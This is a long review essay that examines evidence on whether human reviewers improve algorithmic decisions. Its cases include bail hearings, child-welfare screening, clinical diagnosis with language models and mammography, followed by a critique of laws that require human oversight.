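A simple cut-off of 1 or 2 is more accurate than the doctors, but it misses slightly more patients who needed care. The doctors still passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' two decisions would have changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, and the doctors had the decisions the right way round in 42 of these. With only 100 pairs, they were right in five of the six such pairs, which luck could explain ($\tau$ = 0.061), so a hospital needs a lot of patients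 for the test to be informative.

The result means no algorithm restricted to these nine inputs could capture everything the doctors used, but an algorithm with more inputs might. For example, the score ignores blood thinners, which a hospital could add as an input if its staff record them.

A more serious difficulty is that admission may affect the outcome, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not allow for decisions that do. A patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure, while a patient at home whose bleeding stops by itself counts as not having needed one. Even if doctors admitted one of two identical patients at random, the admitted one might be more likely to have a recorded "need" for treatment. The researchers point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides on the procedure, and that readmissions reveal many wrong discharges. This reduces the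 problem, but it could still explain some of the 42 pairs.

### Using human judgement only where it helps

No two chest X-rays are identical, so the pairing test can't use exact matches for them. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead look for groups of patients that algorithms cannot usefully tell apart. They call a group $S$ indistinguishable, to within a small number $\alpha$, if

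$$\left|\mathrm{Cov}\left(f(X), Y \mid X \in S\right)\right| \le \alpha$$

for every model $f$ of a chosen type, such as a particular kind of neural network. Cov is the covariance, which is near zero when two quantities have no linear relationship. The X-rays in a group may look very different, but within the group, a model's prediction says almost nothing about which patients have the disease.

The method divides all patients into such groups. In each group $k$, it fits a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the expert's opinion $\hat Y$ as $\gamma_k + \beta_k \hat Y$. Where the opinion is unrelated to the outcome, $\beta_k$ is zero and the prediction does not depend on the expert's opinion. For the low-score bleeding patients above, the method would predict a 5% chance of needing treatment for those the doctor sent home and 25% for those the doctor admitted. The mean squared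 error would fall from 0.090 to 0.083.

In general, the method's error in each group satisfies

$$\text{error with the expert} + 4\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(Y,\hat Y)^2 \;\le\; \text{error of any model } f + 2\alpha$$

so a stronger relationship between opinion and outcome guarantees a larger improvement. The result assumes that the groups are already known and that there is no sampling error.

In an X-ray task, algorithms were often more accurate than people on average, but human judgement improved the predictions for a subset of nearly 30% of patients. Researchers can identify this subset in advance, so a hospital could ask for an opinion only for those patients. Human judgement also added a lot when several models agreed. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is a poor reason to skip human review.

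### Randomising who sees the advice

A radiologist's opinion doesn't change whether a lung has collapsed, but jailing a defendant prevents any offence they would have committed if released. Studies of bail decisions therefore have to deal with selective labels, meaning that the outcome of release is observed only for defendants whom judges released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of algorithms in criminal courts, why researchers can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. If judges also respond to things outside the record, jailed and released defendants with the same record are not alike. The assumption therefore rules out private information held by judges, which is what the study is trying to detect.

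*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) avoids this assumption by randomising whether the judge sees an algorithm's recommendation, which is calculated for every case. Because the judge always makes the final decision, such a trial is possible even where the law forbids automated decisions.

A judge can make two kinds of error. One is a false negative, which means releasing someone who then offends. The other is a false positive, which means imposing cash bail on someone who would have been harmless. False negatives are visible, but false positives are not. Let $FN$ and $FP$ be the shares of all cases with each error, and $TN$ the share in which the judge released someone who proved harmless. The subscript 1 means that the judge saw the recommendation and 0 means that the judge did not. Every harmless defendant is either released or given cash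 bail. Because chance divided the cases, the total share of harmless defendants, $h$, is the same in both groups apart from sampling error:

$$TN_1 + FP_1 = h = TN_0 + FP_0$$

Nobody knows $h$, but it cancels when we rearrange the equation:

$$FP_1 - FP_0 = TN_0 - TN_1$$

Researchers can observe both terms on the right. The change in the overall error rate is therefore

$$(FN_1 - FN_0) + (TN_0 - TN_1)$$

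Invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group show how this works:

| | Judge without recommendation | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 150 | 135 |
| Released and harmless | 600 | 605 |
| Given cash bail, behaviour if released unknown | 250 | 260 |

If $H$ defendants in each group are harmless, the judge makes 150 + ($H$ − 600) errors without the recommendation and 135 + ($H$ − 605) with it. The judge therefore makes 20 fewer errors with the recommendation, a difference of two percentage points, whatever $H$ is. But $H$ could be anything from 605 to 850, so the judge's error rate without the recommendation could be anything from 15.5% to 40%.

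The argument holds only if the recommendation affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, and if seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. The first condition would fail if a judge told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved. The method defines a correct decision by what the defendant would do if released without cash bail. If someone would miss court either way, imposing bail therefore counts as correct even though it wouldn't change the outcome.

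### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method to analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and about eight facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turned the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The analysis covered 1,891 first-arrest cases, around 40% of the trial, so its results are interim.

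| | Without PSA | With PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| PSA favoured cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA favoured a signature bond, judge imposed cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, from about 70% to 75.5%. The judge imposed cash bail in 25% to 26% of cases with or without the recommendation, so it changed who had to post cash bail more than how many people had to. The recommendation had no statistically significant effect on overall errors, false positives or false negatives for any of the three kinds of misconduct.

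Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this null result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That is probably right for this tool, but the trial was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. If the recommendation changed only the 5.6% of decisions that account for the extra agreement, it could have reduced errors by at most 5.6 percentage points, even if every change was right. A rough calculation from the published shares gives a margin of error for new crimes of about seven points in either direction. The study's adjustment for defendants' characteristics would narrow this somewhat. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the trial would still have missed a gain of one or two points.

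The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but it still provides evidence about how well the PSA would have done. When the PSA favoured bail and the judge released the defendant, the defendant's behaviour shows which was right. Among the disagreements, the outcome of release is unknown only when the PSA favoured release and the judge imposed bail. Researchers can assume the best and worst possible outcomes in those cases to get a range for the PSA's performance.

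For example, in 195 of the 943 cases where the judge wasn't shown the PSA's recommendation, the PSA recommended bail and the judge didn't impose it. Suppose 5% of these defendants, about 10, committed a violent crime. Following the PSA would have avoided about 10 errors and caused about 185. In another 89 cases, the judge imposed bail against the PSA's recommendation. Even if the PSA was right in all 89, it would have made about 86 more errors than the judge across both groups. For a more common kind of misconduct, which perhaps 30% of the 195 would commit, this calculation doesn't show whether the PSA or the judge did better.

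The trial's actual results follow this pattern. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did, and its overall error rate was clearly higher for violent crime. Llama 3, an older open language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

Whether the judge or the PSA does better depends on how much each error matters. If $\ell$ is the weight given to one unnecessary bail decision relative to one missed offence, the data favoured the judge for missed court dates when $\ell$ was at least 1.63, and for violent crime when it was at least 0.35. The data favoured neither at lower values, and did not clearly favour the PSA at any value between 0.01 and 100.

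### Judges compared with an algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, which they could override. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. If judges could also consider punishment, for example, a decision that looked like a bad prediction might be deliberate.

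A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the share of defendants released by judge $j$ who go on to commit misconduct. $M_{s(j)}$ is what that share would be if the algorithm released the same number of people, starting with those at lowest risk. A positive difference means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

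The second quantity again involves selective labels, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained. The researchers solved this by relying on two facts: cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, 12% of those released commit misconduct when judges release 80% of the group, and 13% do when judges release 90%. Extending the line suggests that 14% would if judges released everyone in the group. Other ways of extrapolating gave similar results. Without random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

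With it, the researchers found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. To see whether private information explained the difference in their performance, the researchers trained a model to predict judges' release decisions from only the facts the original algorithm used. Such a model reproduces how a judge usually treats the record and leaves out whatever else influenced the judge. The good judges did better than the model of themselves, so these other influences helped them. The bad judges did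 worse than the model of themselves, so in their case they were mostly noise.

Some of this noise is identifiable. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict it well. They also detained more low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the good judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. The good judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

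Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study had 62 judges, so the best 10% are only about six people, too few to show what makes a good judge. Some of the useful information was private only because the algorithm didn't use it. Court staff had written the aggravating factors in the report that judges read, so a better algorithm could include them.

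### How both bail studies can be right

The judge in Dane County did better than the algorithm, while most judges in the other city did worse. This may be partly because the algorithms differed. The PSA is used in many places, while the other city had developed its own tool, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. That tool's scores predicted misconduct about as well as a much more complex machine-learning model did. The judges also differed. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the same judge made the decisions with and without the PSA, and that judge may have been a good one.

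But the studies could disagree even about the same judge and the same algorithm, because they made different comparisons. The Dane County study took the PSA's recommendations as they stood, and these favoured cash bail in about 36% of cases, when the judge imposed it in about 25%. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge. In the following invented example, 100 of 1,000 defendants would offend if released:

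| | People given bail | Offenders among them | Unnecessary bail | Missed offenders | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 40 | 210 | 60 | 270 |
| Algorithm, own cut-off | 360 | 65 | 295 | 35 | 330 |
| Algorithm, judge's bail rate | 250 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 250 |

The algorithm makes more errors than the judge at its own cut-off, but fewer when the cut-off is adjusted to match the judge's bail rate. It ranks defendants better than the judge does, but its designers set the cut-off too low for someone who considers a missed offence and unnecessary bail equally bad. If a missed offence is more than 3.4 times as bad, the algorithm is better even at its own cut-off.

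Counting both errors equally also favours leniency when misconduct is rare. If 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime, giving nobody cash bail has an error rate of only 5%, which few people would take as evidence of skill. The Dane County finding therefore shows that replacing the judge with the PSA's recommendations would lead to much more unnecessary bail, but not that the judge is better at telling who is dangerous. Researchers could test that with the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues, which can evaluate any rule calculated from the records, by setting the PSA's cut-off so that it recommends cash bail as often as the judge imposes it.

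The Dane County trial also tests whether seeing an algorithm's advice improves judges' decisions. The other study could not test this because all the judges in the city saw the advice. Judges who see advice can do worse than the algorithm and still do better than they would have done alone.

### A software fault in child-welfare screening

Besides contributing private information, a reviewer may notice that a system has broken down. Researchers could hardly give false risk scores to people deciding whether to investigate reports of child abuse, but a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did so by accident.

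Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 that summarises a family's administrative records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. For some time, the software wrongly read certain inputs as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

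Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. In the same range, more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases they needed approval to reject, and 57% of those where the requirement was a mistake.

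Staff who ignored the score would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases, because these families were at higher risk. The researchers therefore first checked that the tool had changed staff's behaviour. A follow-up paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found that the share of cases investigated rose from 65% to 77% where the correct score indicated an investigation, and fell from 61% to 49% where it did not. Staff were evidently using the score without always following it.

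The follow-up also gives reasons for caution. Among cases with the same correct score, the odds of investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. A score that is too low should not make anyone more worried, so these cases must have differed in other ways. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the fault did not occur at random, so some of what looks like alertness to errors may reflect more alarming phone calls. The errors also had some influence on decisions, since the odds of investigation were about 20% lower when the approval requirement was missing by mistake.

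Staff could correct the scores partly because they heard the call and could look up the same records the software had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. Much of what these reviewers added was a second reading of existing data, which is valuable when the software has a fault but no longer helps once engineers fix it. Testing whether staff know more than a working tool does would require comparing their decisions with the correct scores, for example with the swapping test.

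Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A fault that turns a 9 into a 12 may therefore do little harm, whether or not staff can detect it. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which hundreds of child-protection workers used an algorithm in real time, and reports that human oversight improved efficiency and equity. Because it was an experiment, its evidence doesn't depend on which cases a fault happened to affect.

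### Reviewers who see an algorithm again and again

A reviewer may treat the thousandth recommendation differently from the first. Doctors may come to trust a system too much, tire of its alerts, or gradually learn when it is wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They recommend measuring four effects, shown here with invented accuracy figures for the same month:

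| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always assisted, against never assisted | 66% − 70% = −4 points |
| Immediate | Assisted for the first time, against never assisted | 76% − 70% = +6 points |
| Habituation | Always assisted, against assisted for the first time | 66% − 76% = −10 points |
| Skilling | Unaided after constant assistance, against never assisted | 65% − 70% = −5 points |

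The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, the system helps at first, but doctors then come to rely on it so much that they perform worse than without it. They have also lost some skill, which shows when the system is switched off. If the immediate effect were negative and the habituation effect positive, the hospital would have a different problem, which training doctors before they used the system on patients might solve.

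Many trials randomise each decision separately, as the Dane County trial did, so the same person works with and without advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased estimates of the global effect when past exposure affects later decisions. In the example, doctors would see advice in half their cases, and if habituation and loss of skill are proportional to exposure, their accuracy would be 71% with advice and 67.5% without it. The estimated gain would be 3.5 points, although the system lowers accuracy by four points when doctors use it all the time. Part of the estimated gain would arise because the system had made their unaided decisions worse.

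An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no evidence that recommendations affected the judge's later decisions. But Wang and Baiocchi point out that the researchers who ran the test acknowledged it might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, which randomises reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always have the system, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Comparing reviewers who have just started with long-term users reveals habituation, and comparing those who have just stopped with those who never started reveals changes in skill. The algorithm must stay the same throughout, and it should record its recommendations even when the reviewer can't see them.

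This design needs many reviewers. A trial with five periods has ten patterns of use, and each needs at least one person, preferably several, so an intensive-care unit with eight consultants couldn't run one. Estimates are also less precise than when every decision is randomised separately, because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. For small groups, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler design in which each person is assigned to have the system either always or never. This can estimate the global effect, but it doesn't separate the immediate effect from habituation or show what happens to doctors' skills when the system is taken away.

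## Does human review improve decisions on average?

The claim that human review works can mean three different things. People who use a system may decide better than people without it, better than the system without people, or better than whichever of the two is stronger. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first result human augmentation and the last one human-AI synergy, which is the same as complementarity. They describe an experiment in which the answers differed sharply between two tasks:

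| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel review task, people using the system were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the system alone. A study could therefore seem to support or oppose human review depending on which comparison it reported. On the bird task, people using the system were more accurate than either people or the system alone.

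The right comparison depends on what an organisation can change. Where the law leaves bail to a judge, a court needs to know whether a statistical tool improves the judge's decisions. A hospital deciding whether to pay doctors to check a good system it already has needs to compare the doctors and system together with the system alone. An organisation free to choose any arrangement should compare the combination with whichever performs better alone, the human or the system.

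### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how people, the system and the combination each performed. These papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and contained 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. To compare accuracy, error and quality on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' $g$:

$$g = J \times \frac{\text{mean result together} - \text{mean result of the baseline}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

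$J$ is a number just below 1 that corrects for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a $g$ of 0.5 means a gain of about five points.

| Combination compared with | Average $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
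| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people outperformed the system | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the system outperformed people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 effects came from creation tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance.

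The last two rows matter most for human review. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than a system at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This is plausible, since people made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. But whether the person or the system was better at the task was not randomised, so other differences between the tasks may contribute to the results.

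Simple arithmetic also makes a strong system hard to improve. Suppose a system is right in a share $a$ of cases, and reviewers correct a share $c$ of its errors but spoil a share $w$ of its right answers. Review then raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{w}{c} < \frac{1-a}{a}$$

Reviewers who correct half the errors of a 73% accurate system improve its overall accuracy only if they wrongly change less than about 18% of its correct answers. For a 95% accurate system, the limit is about 2.6%.

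### What the average cannot tell us

The participants included doctors, students and people doing paid tasks online. The type of participant made no statistically significant difference, but the groups also did different tasks, so this is weak evidence that professionals review no better or worse than other people. Most of the experiments used the researchers' own platforms and materials, and participants in them seldom had the private information that a doctor gets at the bedside.

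The search ended three months after the release of GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about current language models. As models improve, they should outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks human review tends to lower accuracy. But people can question a language model and ask it to criticise their own answers, which most earlier systems did not allow.

The average also poorly predicts the result for any particular system. In the comparison with the better of people alone and the system alone, Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 98% of the variation to something other than sampling error. They found no sign of publication bias in that comparison, but they found some in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. Only three experiments assigned different parts of a task to people and the system in advance. The average effect in these experiments was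 +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether such arrangements help or harm.

### Overruling a lie detector

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) studied people reviewing a system that was probably much better than they were. Each of 373 laypeople read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, and judged whether each was true. A fictitious AI gave each account a score from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), and participants answered on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for the others.

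The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true account scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The accurate AI had an AUC of 0.90 by itself, but participants' final answers had an AUC of 0.76. With the weak AI, the AUC was 0.54 for the AI by itself and 0.57 for participants' final answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

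Participants mostly adjusted the AI's scores towards "true". They moved the score an average of 17 points in that direction when the accurate AI classified an account as a lie, but only about 3 points towards "lie" when it classified an account as true.

No group judged the accounts without the AI, but earlier research found that laypeople detect lies no better than chance, so participants probably did better with the accurate AI than they would have alone. The result therefore fits the pattern in the meta-analysis. However, the design may exaggerate the loss, because the researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, and high-confidence predictions were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones. With a real system, reviewers might learn to accept the confident predictions and concentrate on the others.

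### Do experts pass on arbitrary scores?

Two equally good models can give the same person different scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers keep this difference from affecting decisions, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different past data and randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officers saw. The models' scores differed for 73% of applicants, by about two points on average.

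Among those applicants, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of score had little effect on the officers' decisions. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with the higher score raising an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter.

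An officer can also resist arbitrary scores without deciding well. One who never looked at the score would pass this test. The study by Lee and colleagues is good evidence that experts don't simply copy a number when they have essays and recommendation letters to read. It can't show whether the officers or the models chose better students, a question the researchers deliberately avoided because admissions have no agreed correct answer.

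### Physicians with language models

Trials with physicians offer a closer test of current practice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the model made little difference to the physicians' scores but did much better by itself. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two. This system helped clinicians more than GPT-4 had in the earlier trial, and their performance did not differ significantly from that of the AI alone.

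In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer with citations from a system called CORA and could change their own answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The paper emphasises the gain over unaided physicians, but its counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases.

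| Study | Physicians alone | Together | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians with GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 70 clinicians with a collaborative system | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| 46 dermatology physicians with CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The physicians using CORA could have gained another five points by accepting all of its answers. In 219 cases, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 of these cases (64%), while CORA was right in 171 (78%). The study had no control group, so some of the physicians' improvement over their first answers may have come from taking a second look, but this doesn't affect the comparison with CORA.

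Results vary with the task and how a system presents its advice. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, neither a model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, though the format of the advice had a large effect overall.

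One trial did find that students using a model diagnosed more accurately than both students without it and the model alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three cases. Those who could use ChatGPT-4o were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The trial used only three cases, so the model's own result could easily have been different on another set.

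*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, carried out in 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.4. In the trial, 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six real questions of the kind that general doctors send to specialists. They used conventional resources for two questions, GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the other two. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but these still scored below the plans of many AI systems working alone.

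The physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's answers in those conversations. So the physicians knew things the model had missed, but they didn't combine that knowledge well with its recommendations. The scoring may have widened the gap between the physicians and the AI systems, because it often marked a step as missing when a plan only implied it, and experienced doctors may leave obvious steps unsaid.

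Still, the models are not safe to follow blindly. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four specialised medical tools, and found that the systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly because it left out something important. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Written cases also remove one of the main reasons for human review. The doctor and the model read the same text, so the doctor can't notice that the patient looks grey or seems confused about their tablets. These trials show how well doctors use information from a model, but they probably underestimate what doctors could add when seeing a patient in person.

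### A trial with real patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) tested a language model that checked clinicians' notes during each consultation and warned them of possible mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without the model. Clinical officers diagnose and treat patients after completing a three-year diploma.

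Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 patients in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on patients but not a modest benefit.

Reviewers were more likely to find an officer's written diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the AI. An earlier study of almost the same tool in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found 12.7% fewer treatment errors, as rated by physicians. Decisions that reviewers rate more highly may still make little difference to patients, many of whom would have recovered anyway.

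Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 of the most serious warnings. The experts considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28.4%. An officer who had met the patient may sometimes have had a good reason that the record omits, but this is unlikely to explain most of the cases.

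### Breast screening

Mammography provides the strongest evidence that professionals and AI can work well together on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently and may discuss disagreements at a consensus conference. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this with a process in which AI first rated each mammogram's risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read each low- or intermediate-risk mammogram, two read each high-risk one, and all of them could see the AI's findings.

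The trial randomised 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to ordinary double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had a 44% lower reading workload with no significant rise in false alarms.

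Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93). This shows that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but not that it was better.

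MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone. No group used AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* helps fill this gap by comparing Google's system alone with the first radiologist on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the radiologist. It also wrongly flagged 5.7% of women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the radiologist. That is about nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, which later readers of the mammograms could try to filter out.

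In the same study, researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The images there differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram. People monitoring the system's overall results noticed the difference, though a radiologist reading single images might not have.

In most of the decision tasks in the meta-analysis, the person and the system both judged the whole case, and the person usually made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that dividing the work between them might have given better results. MASAI partly divided the work by using the AI's rating to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. But the trial can't show whether this avoids the average loss in the meta-analysis, which is measured against the better of the person or the system alone. A much larger English trial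 began in November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many laws require human review without requiring evidence that it improves decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise officials' freedom to override the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require, and that the policies therefore make bad algorithms look acceptable.

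Green says that if an agency distrusts an algorithm so much that it expects frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Requiring overrides leaves the fault in place and relies on officials to find it case by case.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required written warnings and left the final decision to the judge. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, it needs to be good enough for that purpose.

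Human review can also shift blame from the people who build or choose a system to the people who review its output. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the police leadership had chosen to use it.

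Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The evidence on human decisions corresponds to the comparison with people alone, and the evidence on oversight corresponds to the comparison with the system alone. Most of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied would probably pass the first comparison, but many would fail the second.

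However, the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff using their own judgement reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% to 9%. In a Kentucky study they also cite, judges departed from a recommended default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Such differences support Green's demand for local evidence, but they are not a good reason to assume that review will fail.

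### What average accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human review can also reply that its purposes include accountability as well as accuracy. A judge or doctor can give reasons, answer questions and face an appeal. Green objects that front-line officials often answer for choices made by managers and suppliers. That is a strong objection to making the reviewer solely responsible, but it doesn't justify leaving nobody responsible for the individual decision. An agency can hold the official responsible for how they handled the case and its leaders responsible for the choice of system.

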